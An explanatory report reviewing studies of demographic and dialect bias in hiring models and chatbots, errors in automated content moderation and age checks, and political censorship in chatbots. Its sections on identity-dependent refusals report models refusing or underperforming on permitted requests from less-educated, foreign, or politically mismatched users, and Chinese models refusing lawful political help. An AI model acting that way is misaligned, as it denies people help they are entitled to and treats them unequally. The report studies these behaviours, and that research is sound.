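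Karvonen and Marks had more success by changing the models' activations, the long lists of numbers that represent text inside a language model. They averaged the activations for texts about each of two groups and used the difference between the averages as a direction representing race or gender. While the model processed a résumé, they shifted its activations to the midpoint along that direction, so that the activations represented the candidate as belonging to neither group. This cut the gaps to under 2.5 points in every test and usually to under 1.

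The method also worked when the clue was an alumni network at a historically Black college instead of a name. It lowered two of the four models' scores on a standard knowledge test by less than half a point, but lowered Gemma 3 12B's score by 3.7 points. The method requires access to the model's internals, which an employer that rents a commercial model over the internet does not have.

The experiment shows convincingly that a model's passing with a short, tidy prompt is weak evidence that it will pass with a longer one. Its largest gaps, about 12 points, are not good estimates for real hiring, because the résumés came from one occupational field and most prompts still lacked a detailed job description.

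### Judging people by their dialect

Dialect can reveal group membership without any name. In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) adapted a technique in which linguists play recordings in two dialects and ask listeners to judge the speakers. They used 2,019 tweets in African American Vernacular English, each with a translation into standard American English. One tweet began "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation began "I am so happy". They also used unpaired tweets, because speakers of different dialects often write about different subjects.

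Researchers asked 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, what sort of person would write texts in African American English or standard English. GPT-3.5's strongest associations included "brilliant" and "passionate" when it was asked directly about African Americans, but "lazy" and "dirty" when it was given only text in the dialect. In hypothetical trials where the defendant's words were the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7% of the time when those words were in African American English and 62.1% when they were in standard English. When the defendant was guilty of first-degree murder, the models chose death over life imprisonment 27.7% of the time for African American English and 22.8% for standard English.

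Courts do not decide cases on a single tweet, so these rates do not predict what a working system would do. The difference between the models' open statements about African Americans and their reactions to the dialect is more informative. Training on human feedback had made the statements much kinder but had no clear effect on the reactions. Hofmann and colleagues argue that developers filter out racism they can recognise, and that few had thought to look for prejudice against a dialect.

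Later models also show dialect bias. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini rate dialect and standard English versions of the same tweets from 1 to 5 on traits such as intelligence and rudeness. All three rated the standard English versions more favourably. The differences grew when a model was given both versions together, by about half on average for DeepSeek-V3. Employers often want applicants ranked, so a test that gives the model one applicant at a time could understate the bias in recruitment.

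Some of the difference may be a reaction to informality. The models were rating the tweets, not their authors, and when they rated tweets separately, the largest differences were for articulation, incoherence and unsophistication. A casual tweet in any dialect might be rated worse on those traits than a tidied-up version. Informality is a weaker explanation for the dialect's lower scores on intelligence.

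### Why studies find opposite biases

Gao and colleagues found that recent models tended to favour Black applicants, while Kondapally and colleagues found that models of a similar age gave lower ratings to a dialect that many Black Americans speak. Both findings can be true. If developers train models to be careful around recognisable signs of race, that training may affect how the models respond to a name on a résumé but not to a verb form. Nobody has shown this by testing names and dialect on the same models with the same hiring task.

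The preference for women appears more consistently. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) cites a study by Rozado that found it in nearly all of 22 models, across 70 professions. But in the results from Singapore, résumés suggesting Chinese or Caucasian men did better than those suggesting Malay or Indian women. Evidence from India is mixed. According to *Can AI Judge You?*, one study found that models shortlisted applicants with dominant-caste names more often, while another found no significant effect from changing the names in interview transcripts to suggest different castes, genders and regions. Developers may have corrected the biases that Americans study most and left others alone, though differences in the tests could also explain the pattern.

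The effect can also depend on a combination of characteristics, as at iTutorGroup. In a large experiment, An and colleagues found higher scores for women's names but lower scores for Black men's names.

Results also depend on what researchers ask the model to produce. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026) cites work by Sorokovikova and colleagues that found the most bias in salary negotiation advice and negligible bias in answers to benchmark questions. It also notes that studies use different candidates and designs, so two studies may disagree because of the models or the type of output. An employer would learn more from testing its own model with its own prompts than from averaging the published findings.

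A preference for Black or female applicants is still disparate treatment if the model acts on race or sex. Applicants may also find it hard to avoid such a bias by going to another employer, because the same people will keep losing out if most employers' models share it. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) compared how models rated job applicants before and after post-training. Post-training moved the average age bias by only 0.075 points on a ten-point scale, but made the biases of different models more alike.

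### The same question from users with different names

Most people use chatbots for their own tasks, not to judge others. Eloundou and colleagues studied how ChatGPT treats its users by taking real opening messages and generating new responses as if the user had a different name. They collected about 1.1 million messages covering 66 common tasks. They used GPT-4o to compare the responses because the messages were private and there were too many responses for people to read.

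A chatbot can answer the same person's question differently each time, so a single pair of answers can't show that the user's name made the difference. Suppose a user asks for project ideas for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. If John gets engineering projects and Mary gets education projects, the pair looks like a stereotype, but chance alone would sometimes produce it, and would produce the reverse just as often. The researchers therefore subtracted the rate of reversed stereotypes from the rate of stereotypes. In their example of such a request, ChatGPT's answers did vary with the name, but the difference disappeared when the request was changed from "5" projects to "some" projects.

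"First-Person Fairness in Chatbots" found no significant difference in response quality by gender or race. Harmful gender stereotypes appeared in fewer than 0.1% of response pairs for ordinary requests. The rate was higher for open-ended tasks, and above 2% when GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote stories. Before the last stage of training, the rates were roughly 3 to 12 times as high, which supports the view that post-training reduces some biases.

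These results are reassuring for gender but less secure for race, because GPT-4o's ratings matched human judgements less well for race. The correlation was 0.86 for gender but only 0.34 for comparisons of Hispanic and white names. Outsiders cannot repeat the analysis of the private messages. The study also used the same wording for every user, so it could not detect worse service for people who write differently. Raman and colleagues argue that companies building products on these models should disclose how they personalise responses and test the effects themselves, because they know more about their users.

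### Refusals and errors that depend on who asks

In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put short user biographies before 1,817 multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B all answered the misconception questions less accurately when the biography described a user with little education or weaker English.

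Claude also refused to answer almost 11% of the time for less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. It told one such user that the question seemed outside "the scope of your life experiences in your small village", though it gave other users the right answer. The other two models showed no such rise in refusals. The researchers acknowledge that the biographies were caricatures, and few people introduce themselves that way. However, a memory feature could gradually build a similar profile.

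Chatbots can also treat users differently by their politics. *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans* (Li, Chen and Saphra, 2024) tested GPT-3.5 with invented users who asked it to argue for contested policies. The model refused to argue for conservative positions 44% of the time for conservative users and 76% for liberal users. For liberal positions, it refused conservative users 68% of the time and liberal users 40%. The test included only requests that the model sometimes refused and sometimes fulfilled, so these rates are much higher than ordinary users would see. Even so, the model was much more likely to refuse when users asked for arguments for views they did not hold.

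The same study reported more refusals for women and Asian Americans who asked for illegal or restricted information. This result is weaker because the study represented each identity with only five invented people, and two sets of invented people of the same race could get significantly different refusal rates on these requests.

Newer evidence is patchy, but it looks more worrying in medicine than in programming help. *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* found that the demographics of users asking for programming help mainly affected language and style, not technical content. In medicine, *StabilityBench* (2026) cites research in which models judged a case's urgency differently depending on the patient's demographic features.

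In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) compared the effects of stated identity and dialect. They asked two models to complete 2,219 sentence openings from Wikipedia on gender, race, religion and politics. Some prompts described the user as a Black, white or Singaporean man who worked as a sales executive. Others had no biography, but the instruction was written in African American Vernacular English, Singapore English or standard English. Qwen3-VL 8B never refused. Gemma 3 12B was 7.5 percentage points more likely to refuse a user who said he was Black than one who said he was white.

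Refusals fell sharply when the prompt used dialect instead of a biography, mostly because the biography was left out. Only 38 of Gemma's 1,743 refusals were explicit. The rest were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt, which looks more like confusion over an unfinished sentence than caution. Gemma gave 630 evasions for the Black biography, 116 for African American Vernacular English and 95 for standard English with no biography. Haq and Saldías conclude that dialect bypasses the model's safety training, but that doesn't explain why standard English without a biography drew slightly fewer evasions than dialect. The gap between the Black and white biographies remains, and a user who had to ask again because of it still got worse service.

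## How automated moderation removes lawful speech

A chatbot's training is not the only thing that can keep text from reaching a reader. Many companies also run separate filters, which check what people post on a platform, or what passes between a user and a chatbot, and flag whatever seems to break the rules. One of these filters, Perspective API from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, handled 500 million requests a day in 2021, according to Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*. (An API is an interface that lets one company's software use another's.)

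### From a written rule to a removed post

Moderation starts with a policy, such as a ban on hate speech. For the older kind of filter, people label thousands of example posts as acceptable or unacceptable, and a classifier learns to predict the labels. It gives each new post a score, often one for each category of violation. The website that uses the filter chooses a threshold and decides what happens to posts that score above it. It can delete them, hold them for a while, block them in some countries, put them behind an age barrier or stop recommending them.

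Some websites have moderators check the flagged posts, and others have them check only the posts that score close to the threshold. Websites with little money may let the software delete posts by itself, which Jigsaw advises against. People whose posts are deleted this way may be able to appeal.

In newer filters, a large language model reads the written policy. Google's ShieldGemma receives a rule and a post, and estimates the probability that the post violates the rule. A platform can change its policy by editing a sentence instead of relabeling thousands of posts. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) reports that platforms are turning to such models as Jigsaw retires Perspective. At Meta, language models had replaced human reviewers for about half of review requests by June 2026, according to *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway* (Wallace,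 2026).

Chatbot companies can filter the user's prompt, the model's answer or both. *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation* (Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI runs its moderation filter on text its models have already written, before the user sees it. Lipphardt and colleagues (2026) found stricter moderation in chatbots' web interfaces, which suggests companies add filtering there.

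Some restrictions don't depend on what anyone wrote. On October 17, 2026, Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, a US protest coalition, for about 90 minutes during a national day of action. Meta first blamed unusually heavy posting, sharing or commenting. The next day it said its security systems had detected an AI tool reading profiles and posts. If either explanation is right, testing a text filter on sample posts could not have revealed the problem.

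### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a platform receives 1,000,000 posts and 1% of them break its rules. Its filter catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the posts that follow the rules.

| | Posts that break the rules | Posts that follow the rules |
|---|---|---|
| **Received** | 10,000 | 990,000 |
| **Flagged** | 9,000 | 19,800 |

Only 9,000 of the 28,800 flags are right, or 31%. The false positive rate of 2% sounds low, but it applies to 99 times as many posts as the catch rate does. If *p* is the share of posts that break the rules, *c* the share of those that the filter catches and *f* the false positive rate, then

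share of flags that are right = *pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Now suppose the false positive rate is twice as high, 4%, for posts in one dialect, and that the same share of those posts, 1%, break the rules. Per million posts, the filter still correctly flags 9,000 but now wrongly flags 39,600, so only about 19% of its flags are correct. If the platform deletes whatever the filter flags, more than four in five of the posts it deletes in that dialect break no rules.

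Test collections can hide this problem because they often contain far more abuse than a real platform. If half of the million posts broke the rules, the same filter would make 450,000 correct flags and 10,000 wrong ones, so 98% of its flags would be right. Hartmann and colleagues used collections that were half hateful and half harmless. Such collections are sensible for comparing error rates, but the share of correct flags in these tests is a poor guide to the share on a live platform. The error rates may also differ on a live platform, since the harmless texts in these collections tend to be harder to judge than ordinary posts.

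### Why harmless posts about some groups score higher

Hartmann and colleagues sent more than five million queries to five commercial moderation services in 2024. The table gives results for four of them on two collections. Civil Comments contains fairly long comments written by people, and ToxiGen contains mostly machine-written texts, many of which insult a group without using a slur. (The fifth service, OpenAI's, is missing because its published error rates on ToxiGen do not match its published accuracy.)

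| Service | Civil Comments: harmless texts flagged | Civil Comments: hateful texts missed | ToxiGen: harmless texts flagged | ToxiGen: hateful texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.5% | 8.1% | 7.2% | 51.9% |
| Google Natural Language | 58.4% | 1.8% | 39.1% | 35.5% |
| Microsoft Azure | 20.4% | 28.1% | 16.4% | 63.9% |
| Perspective | 3.3% | 20.9% | 1.2% | 75.4% |

Errors were much more common for texts about some groups. ToxiGen had 200 hateful and 200 harmless texts about Jewish people. Google's service flagged 385 of the 400, so it must have flagged at least 185 of the harmless ones.

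The likely cause is that words for these groups often appear in abuse. In HateXplain, another of the collections, 85% of the sentences that contained one of the neutral identity words under test were labelled as hate speech. A classifier trained on such data can lower its overall error by treating these words as signs of hate.

The researchers ran a matched-pair test that swapped terms for marginalised groups with terms for dominant ones to isolate the effect of the words. The word "gay" raised the score by 0.24 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, while "LGBTQ+" raised it by only 0.05. With a threshold of 0.5, an increase of 0.24 would make a harmless sentence that scored 0.3 count as a violation. The effect was small for words about women and Black people, and words for Latino people usually lowered the score.

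Proebsting and colleagues measured the same problem as a ratio, dividing the false positive rate for texts about a group by the rate for all texts. They ran about 570,000 texts through five services, including Perspective, OpenAI's filter and Anthropic's Claude with a moderation prompt. Most of the services wrongly flagged texts about at least one group at two to three times the overall rate, or gave them scores two to three times the overall level. Perspective did best, and its highest ratio was 1.58, for texts about LGBT people. Its developer, Jigsaw, had worked on this bias for years, so the result suggests that developers can reduce it.

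The worst-affected group was not always a marginalised one. In a set made up mostly of film and television summaries, Claude wrongly flagged about 25% of the acceptable texts about men, compared with 8% of all acceptable texts. The researchers counted a summary as acceptable if the film or programme was rated suitable for teenagers, and 32 of 50 sampled errors by Claude on this set involved violence. The higher rate for men therefore probably reflects violent plots more than prejudice, though the errors still matter to screenwriters whose thrillers are blocked.

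The reasons for wrong flags also followed stereotypes. The filters tended to flag texts about disability for self-harm, texts about non-Christian religions for hate, and texts about sexual orientation, including heterosexuality, for sexual content. Someone discussing a disability or an illness with a chatbot could therefore have their messages wrongly flagged for self-harm. *AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations* (2026) notes that chatbots' guardrails already restrict talk of self-harm, trauma and abuse, which are common subjects in therapy.

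OpenAI had tried to remove the bias by training its filter on template sentences with different identity words inserted. On similar templates, the filter wrongly flagged texts about non-Christian religions at a tenth of the overall rate, but across the full set of online comments and tweets, it wrongly flagged them at 2.2 times the overall rate. Even on the templates, it wrongly flagged LGBT terms at 3.6 times the overall rate. The training may have taught the filter to ignore certain words in simple sentences but not to understand arguments about religion.

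### Reclaimed slurs, quoted abuse and dialect

These ratios are for text about a group, which its members may not have written. A filter can also misclassify what members of a group say to each other. For instance, some Black, gay and female users now use slurs that others once used against them to express affection or pride.

Chance and Chang tested eight language-model moderators on 300 posts, each containing a racist, a homophobic or a sexist slur. Members of the targeted groups had labelled each use as reclaimed or derogatory. The researchers measured agreement between the models and the majority label with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Across all posts, the models scored between −0.10 and 0.30. They did best on the sexist slur and worst on the racist one, where almost every score was below zero.

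The people who labelled the posts disagreed most about the racist slur, so the results don't establish that the models understand Black users least. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026), the study that produced the labels, measured agreement among members of each group on a similar scale and found 0.21 for the sexist slur, 0.15 for the homophobic one and 0.06 for the racist one. A model can hardly match a majority label reliably when a different handful of labellers might have produced a different majority. The study had only 21 labellers, recruited through networks for AI researchers.

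One result does not depend on these labels. WildGuard, a filter from the research institute AI2, flagged every reclaimed use and nearly every derogatory one, so it was in effect flagging the slur regardless of how it was used. Its developers designed it mainly to check requests to chatbots, so moderating a platform's posts is outside its purpose. But even in a chatbot, it could block a user who asks for help editing a poem that contains a reclaimed slur.

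The meaning of a slur often depends on who is speaking, which a filter that sees only the post may be unable to determine. Chance and colleagues asked their labellers whether they would report each post if its author belonged to the group targeted by the slur, and whether they would report it if the author did not. For the racist and homophobic slurs, Perspective's scores were closer to the labellers' answers about authors outside the group.

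The services also wrongly flag counter-speech, which answers abuse and often quotes it. Hartmann and colleagues examined 928 texts that were labelled harmless but that the services had flagged, and attributed 6% to 9% of each service's errors to counter-speech. Neutral sentences that merely contained an identity word accounted for 6% to 27%, and descriptive statements for 9% to 35%. The two researchers who sorted the texts judged 2% to 13% of these supposed errors to be hateful after all and were unsure about roughly another tenth, so the published false positive rates are probably a little too high.

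They attributed up to 7% of the errors to dialect. This share depends on how many of the texts were in dialect, so it does not measure how often the filters flag dialect speakers. Earlier research they cite found that hate-speech labels were more strongly associated with features of African American English than with features of white-aligned English. When labellers mistake ordinary dialect words for insults, they pass the error on to the classifier trained on their labels.

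Language models may not solve the problem, since they also show bias based on people's dialect. Kondapally and colleagues found that telling a model which dialect a text is in sometimes made this bias worse. They propose training the model further (fine-tuning) to treat both dialect versions of a text alike.

### Languages with little data

Both large audits used English text, the easiest case for most filters. Wisniak explains that developers of multilingual models often make up for a shortage of data by training on machine translations. The genuine text they have in languages such as Amharic or Haitian Creole may come largely from Wikipedia or religious works, which don't resemble how people write to their friends. Adding languages to a model can also make it worse at the ones it already handles, so developers have a commercial reason to favour the languages of wealthy markets.

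Automatic translation can reverse the meaning of a political comment, even in a language with plenty of training data. During Brazil's 2026 election, President Lula's campaign complained that Meta's automatic translation had changed "future prisoner" to "future president" in a Portuguese comment about his opponent. The complaint concerned a translation shown to readers, not a moderation decision, but a moderation filter trained on translated text could learn from similar mistakes.

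Meta employees told the *Guardian* that the company's AI moderation often misses nuance, particularly outside English, and takes down posts that should stay up (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). Meta rejected the criticism. Staff accounts are useful evidence of a problem but cannot establish how common it is, and published error rates by language are scarce. One proposed remedy is to let the model look up relevant documents, such as notes on local slurs, before it decides. *Mod-Guide* (2026) found little research on whether this works for posts about minorities in languages other than English.

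### Where to set the threshold

A platform that wants fewer wrong removals can raise its threshold. Suppose the filter in the earlier example then catches 70% of the posts that break the rules and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. Wrong flags fall from 19,800 to 4,950, and 59% of flags are correct, but 3,000 posts that break the rules stay up instead of 1,000.

The best argument for a low threshold is that abuse silences people too. A user who receives threats whenever she posts may stop posting, and her silence won't appear in any record of removals. APC's *Meta's AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*, from a network of digital-rights organisations, warns that online abuse in the region has turned into persecution offline. It also cites research by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which found that after Elon Musk bought Twitter, now X, and cut its safety staff, use of derogatory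 terms rose by 58% for gay men and 62% for transgender people. Such counts may include some reclaimed uses because they are based on words alone, as some filters are. But the organisation also cites a survey in which LGBT activists and groups reported worse harassment.

Part of the case for a high threshold is that, when violations are rare, a low one can remove several harmless posts for each abusive one. These errors can fall on the people the rule is meant to protect. A filter that relies on slurs and identity words may remove a gay user's joke, or a reply that quotes an insult, while leaving up a coded attack that contains no such words. Lowering the threshold would catch more coded attacks but also remove more of these jokes and replies.

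Neither argument supports using the same threshold for every filter. On ToxiGen, Perspective scored a randomly chosen hateful text above a randomly chosen harmless one about 83% of the time. At the threshold used, however, it missed three-quarters of the hateful texts and flagged almost none of the harmless ones, so a lower threshold would make sense there. On HateXplain's short posts, Google's service ranked the hateful post higher only 52% of the time, which is about what chance would produce, and changing the threshold cannot fix that. Hartmann and colleagues recommend that providers give customers better guidance on thresholds.

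Changing the policy can have much the same effect as changing the threshold. Chance and Chang added a statement to ShieldGemma's instructions that reclaimed language is not a violation. The estimated probability of a violation fell by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed uses and 0.06 for derogatory ones. The model became much better at recognising reclaimed uses but more likely to miss real abuse. The researchers conclude that it got no better at telling reclaimed uses from derogatory ones. The larger drop for reclaimed uses could mean that it improved slightly, though scores for the derogatory posts may have had less room to fall.

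The choice of filter may matter as much as the threshold. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes gave seven systems the same constructed sentences about different groups and found that what counted as hate speech depended largely on the system. The systems agreed more about race, gender and sexual orientation than about education, interests and class, according to a summary by the Annenberg School for Communication. One platform could therefore remove a post that another with the same written rule leaves up, because they use different filters.

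A reasonable compromise is to delete posts automatically only when their scores are very high and have people review the uncertain cases. Human review costs money, and the work can be distressing and badly paid. Platforms seem to be moving towards more automation. Meta wants to automate at least 90% of reviews for some kinds of violation by the end of 2026, and says its new systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people while finding 10% more violations. Those figures are averages, and a system can improve on average while getting worse for speakers of one dialect. During the Brazilian election, Meta told the electoral court that a person would review any automatic restriction on the presidential campaigns' advertising accounts within two hours. Extending that safeguard to everyone would be very expensive.

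### Age checks that turn adults away

Some websites must keep children away from material that adults may lawfully see, and some of these sites estimate a visitor's age from a picture of their face. Here a false positive is an adult the software mistakes for a child. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026) cites 2024 tests by NIST in which even the best algorithms misjudged teenagers' ages by about three to five years on average. A 17-year-old might pass for 20, so a cautious website may require an estimated age well above 18. With a cut-off of 23, the site would turn away every visitor aged 18 to 22 even if its estimates were perfectly accurate, unless it offered them another way to prove their age.

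Some adults face this problem long after their early twenties. *Facial Analysis Systems and Down Syndrome* (2025) found that two age-estimation models assigned adults with Down syndrome to children's age ranges. In one set of results, software placed 15 of 51 pictures of people in their twenties in the 10–19 range, and 3 of 22 pictures of people in their thirties in that range or a younger one. The samples are small, and the 10–19 range includes some adults, so these figures don't show how often a real age check would reject people. But someone in their thirties whose age the software estimates as nine would fail almost any cut-off. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* warns that accuracy may also vary with gender, skin colour and facial deformities. Offering other ways to prove age would help, but people in the affected groups would then have to show documents more often than everyone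 else to read the same lawful material.

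## Why chatbots refuse or soften political subjects

A chatbot's developer can influence how it handles politics long before any filter checks its output, because the chatbot generates its own material, whereas a platform's moderation filter works on material that someone else has written. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, describe the methods in the order developers apply them: selecting the training data, adjusting the trained model, giving it standing instructions and filtering its inputs or outputs. The methods developers use to stop a chatbot from explaining how to build a bomb can also suppress criticism of a president.

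### From training data to output filter

Developers first train a language model on an enormous collection of text. They remove some of it beforehand, usually spam, pornography and personal information, and they could remove text about a political event in the same way. A model trained without any text about a massacre can't describe it unless later training or a document in the chat supplies the facts. Otherwise, the user would probably get a vague or invented answer, with no sign that anything was missing. This method changes a model most deeply but is also the most expensive, because the developer has to train the model from scratch.

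The next stage is post-training. In the most common version, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and developers train the chatbot to give answers that the second model scores highly. In another version, a model evaluates the answers against written principles. Whoever picks the raters or writes the principles decides what counts as a good answer.

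Post-training produces refusals whose wording varies between answers. These refusals remain when someone downloads the model, because post-training changes its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. But further training can undo them. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes work on DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone can download. Some developers retrained it on factual answers to questions it had refused, and others edited the weights most closely linked to censorship. Both groups reduced its political refusals while largely preserving its other abilities.

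System instructions are hidden text that the company places before the user's first message. The company can change them in minutes at almost no cost. According to Ball and Hackemann, edits to these instructions apparently caused abrupt shifts in the politics of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI. One edit added an instruction to be more "politically incorrect", and Grok went on to praise Hitler. A sudden change in many answers, without a new model, is typical of an edit to system instructions.

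The last layer is a separate filter on the prompt or the answer. *Financial Times* journalists watched the Chinese model Yi-large write an answer critical of Xi Jinping before a refusal replaced it. That is good evidence of a filter, since the model had already produced the answer.

### What the form of a refusal reveals

In "What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About", Noels and colleagues sorted refusals into three types and tried to infer from each refusal which layer had produced it.

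| Type | What the user or researcher receives | Assumed source |
|---|---|---|
| Error | An error message and no answer | A separate filter |
| Canned | The same stock reply to many different questions | A separate filter |
| Generated | A refusal in the model's own varied wording | Post-training |

Researchers asked 14 models from the United States, China, Russia, France and Israel to "Tell me about" each of 2,371 political figures, using as many of the six official United Nations languages as each model supported. Of the 156,486 responses, 3.3% were refusals. Only DeepSeek and Gemini returned errors, and Gemini returned them far more often with its default safety filters on. Canned replies came from two Russian models, GigaChat and YandexGPT, and occasionally from Baidu's Wenxiaoyan. Every model generated some refusals itself.

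The Russian models refused most often when asked in Russian and about people born in Russia. DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen refused more questions about Chinese figures than about others. Gemini, with its filters on, refused most often about people from the United States and other developed countries. These results suggest that some companies restrict what their chatbots write about politics in their home countries, though several models showed no such pattern.

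The researchers looked for omissions by comparing the models' answers. If at least 80% of the models that described a person mentioned something, such as an accusation of war crimes, leaving it out counted as soft censorship. Wenxiaoyan rarely refused to discuss Chinese figures but often omitted something about them, so counting only refusals would have made it look open. This result is shaky because the models reached 80% agreement for only 9 of the 57 figures born in China. Most of the models were also Western, so the standard for a full answer was largely Western. Wenxiaoyan's answers were shorter than most, which may explain some of the omissions.

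The three types suggest which layer is responsible but do not identify it with certainty. Post-training could make a model repeat one fixed sentence, which would look like a canned reply from a filter. A generated refusal may mean only that the model lacks information about who the person is.

### Political filtering that the law requires

Deliberate political filtering is clearest in China, where the Interim Measures for generative AI took effect in August 2023. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) explains how the Measures work. Article 4 requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbids content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. Under Article 17, a company whose service could shape public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm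 with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) before release. In 2024, 238 services registered.

Ball and Hackemann cite a report that the CAC requires companies to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions to test whether a model's answers are "safe", and another 5,000 to 10,000 that the model must refuse. About half of the second set concerns political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. After an enforcement campaign in 2025, the CAC announced that one company, BaiChuan, had stopped using questionable data sources and that others had become better at blocking politically sensitive content. A more detailed national standard took effect in November 2025, according to *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. CSET considers it unclear how far the authorities can enforce the stricter parts of the standard in such a competitive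 industry.

Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. They drew the questions from Human Rights Watch reports, blocked Wikipedia pages and events that censors had suppressed on social media. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. None of the five American models refused more than 3% of the time. DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate about 22% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons.

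The gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, which counts against the explanation that Chinese companies have weaker technology or different customers. ChatGLM, which refused least among the Chinese models, was the only one released before the Measures took effect. That fits the theory that the law causes refusals, although ChatGLM's academic origins could also explain its low refusal rate. Pan and Xu say that their study does not prove causation.

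In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and varied only the names of the cities and the government. The table shows how often four Chinese and four American models explicitly refused the requests in English.

| Setting of the request | Chinese models | American models |
|---|---|---|
| China | 86.1% | 22.9% |
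| A foreign democracy | 24.0% | 0% |
| A fictional place | 28.5% | 0.3% |

Caution about politics alone would not explain why refusal rates differed across the three settings. The Chinese models also refused 60% of requests for help organising other people, compared with 33% of requests to express an opinion. They refused to help organise support for the government more often (54%) than they refused to write criticism of it (42%). Organising something non-political raised refusals by only 8 points. Earlier research found a similar pattern on Chinese social media, where censors tolerated much criticism but removed posts that could bring people together.

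The match is imperfect, because the models refused 42% of requests for plain criticism, much more than that research would predict. Yet the models could tell criticism from mobilisation. When Liu and colleagues asked them to classify the requests instead of fulfilling them, the three models that never refused this task correctly labelled 95% of the critical opinions as not mobilising anyone. A company has good reason to block too much if it fears punishment for what its chatbot lets through but not for what it blocks.

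### Answers that change with the language

Liu and colleagues repeated the test on the Chinese models in Chinese. The gap in explicit refusals between requests about China and requests about a foreign country was 20 points, down from 62 in English. However, 23% of the answers to political requests were deflections, compared with 2% in English. These answers sent the user to official channels or hedged so heavily that they gave little help. Counting deflections as failures to help widened the gap, but it remained smaller than in English.

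Language can also change the slant of an answer without causing a refusal. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) tested nine models that process both images and text, including some from outside China. All nine framed their answers in line with the Chinese state's position more often in Chinese than in English, by 3 to 26 percentage points. Their overall refusal rate, however, was slightly lower in Chinese. Pan and Xu had found more refusals in Chinese, so the effect of language on refusals seems to depend on the models and the questions. An auditor who tested only in English, or counted only refusals, could miss much of the restriction.

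The slant in models from other countries is hard to attribute to the Chinese regulations. According to the translation in Sidley's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), the Measures do not apply to companies that offer no service to the public in China. Those models may have picked up the slant from their training data.

### State media in the training data

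A government that controls its newspapers also controls part of the text that foreign companies use to train their models. Waight, Yang and colleagues investigated how this control affects the models in six linked studies (*State media control influences large language models*, *Nature*, 2026).

Researchers started with about 530,000 newspaper articles that followed scripts from the Chinese government and about 200,000 from an app that teaches Xi Jinping's ideas. They searched for long matching passages in the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training models. More than 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the total, about 41 times as many as came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, 3% to 24% matched. Only 12% of the matches came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked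 those sites would still collect most of the material.

OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training data, so the researchers looked for signs of memorisation. They gave commercial models the first 10 words of 20-word phrases typical of state media. The models completed 3% to 10% of the phrases correctly, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the Chinese web. Their training data therefore probably included state media material.

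To find out whether such material changes a model's answers, the researchers further trained copies of Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta that had been trained on little Chinese text. They trained one copy on scripted articles, another on unscripted articles from state-controlled media on similar subjects and dates, and a third on ordinary Chinese web pages. After only 6,400 scripted articles, almost 80% of the first copy's answers were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's. The other two copies' answers also became more favourable, but by less. After 64,000 scripted articles, the model answered the question "Is China an autocracy?" by calling China a democratic country, whereas the original model had called it autocratic.

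The effect was strongest in Chinese, which suggested a test for commercial models. The researchers put the same political questions to GPT-3.5 in Chinese and in English and translated the answers into one language. They then showed the answers in pairs to nine assistants, without saying which language each prompt had been in. The assistants judged the answer from the Chinese prompt more favourable to China's government 75% of the time, compared with about 50% for questions unrelated to China. When another language model judged the answers, the figures for questions about China ranged from 69% for Claude Sonnet to 88% for Claude Opus. Real users' questions gave similar results.

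The sixth study covered 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of a language. The less free a country's press, the more models' answers in its language tended to favour its government, compared with their answers in English. This is a correlation, and people in those countries might write more warmly about their governments for other reasons. The Llama experiment is the best evidence of a causal effect, but nobody outside the companies knows how closely it resembles commercial training. The researchers concede that no single study settles the matter, but argue that state media best explains all six results. They also repeated the memorisation, language and 37-country tests on models that were new when the paper came out.

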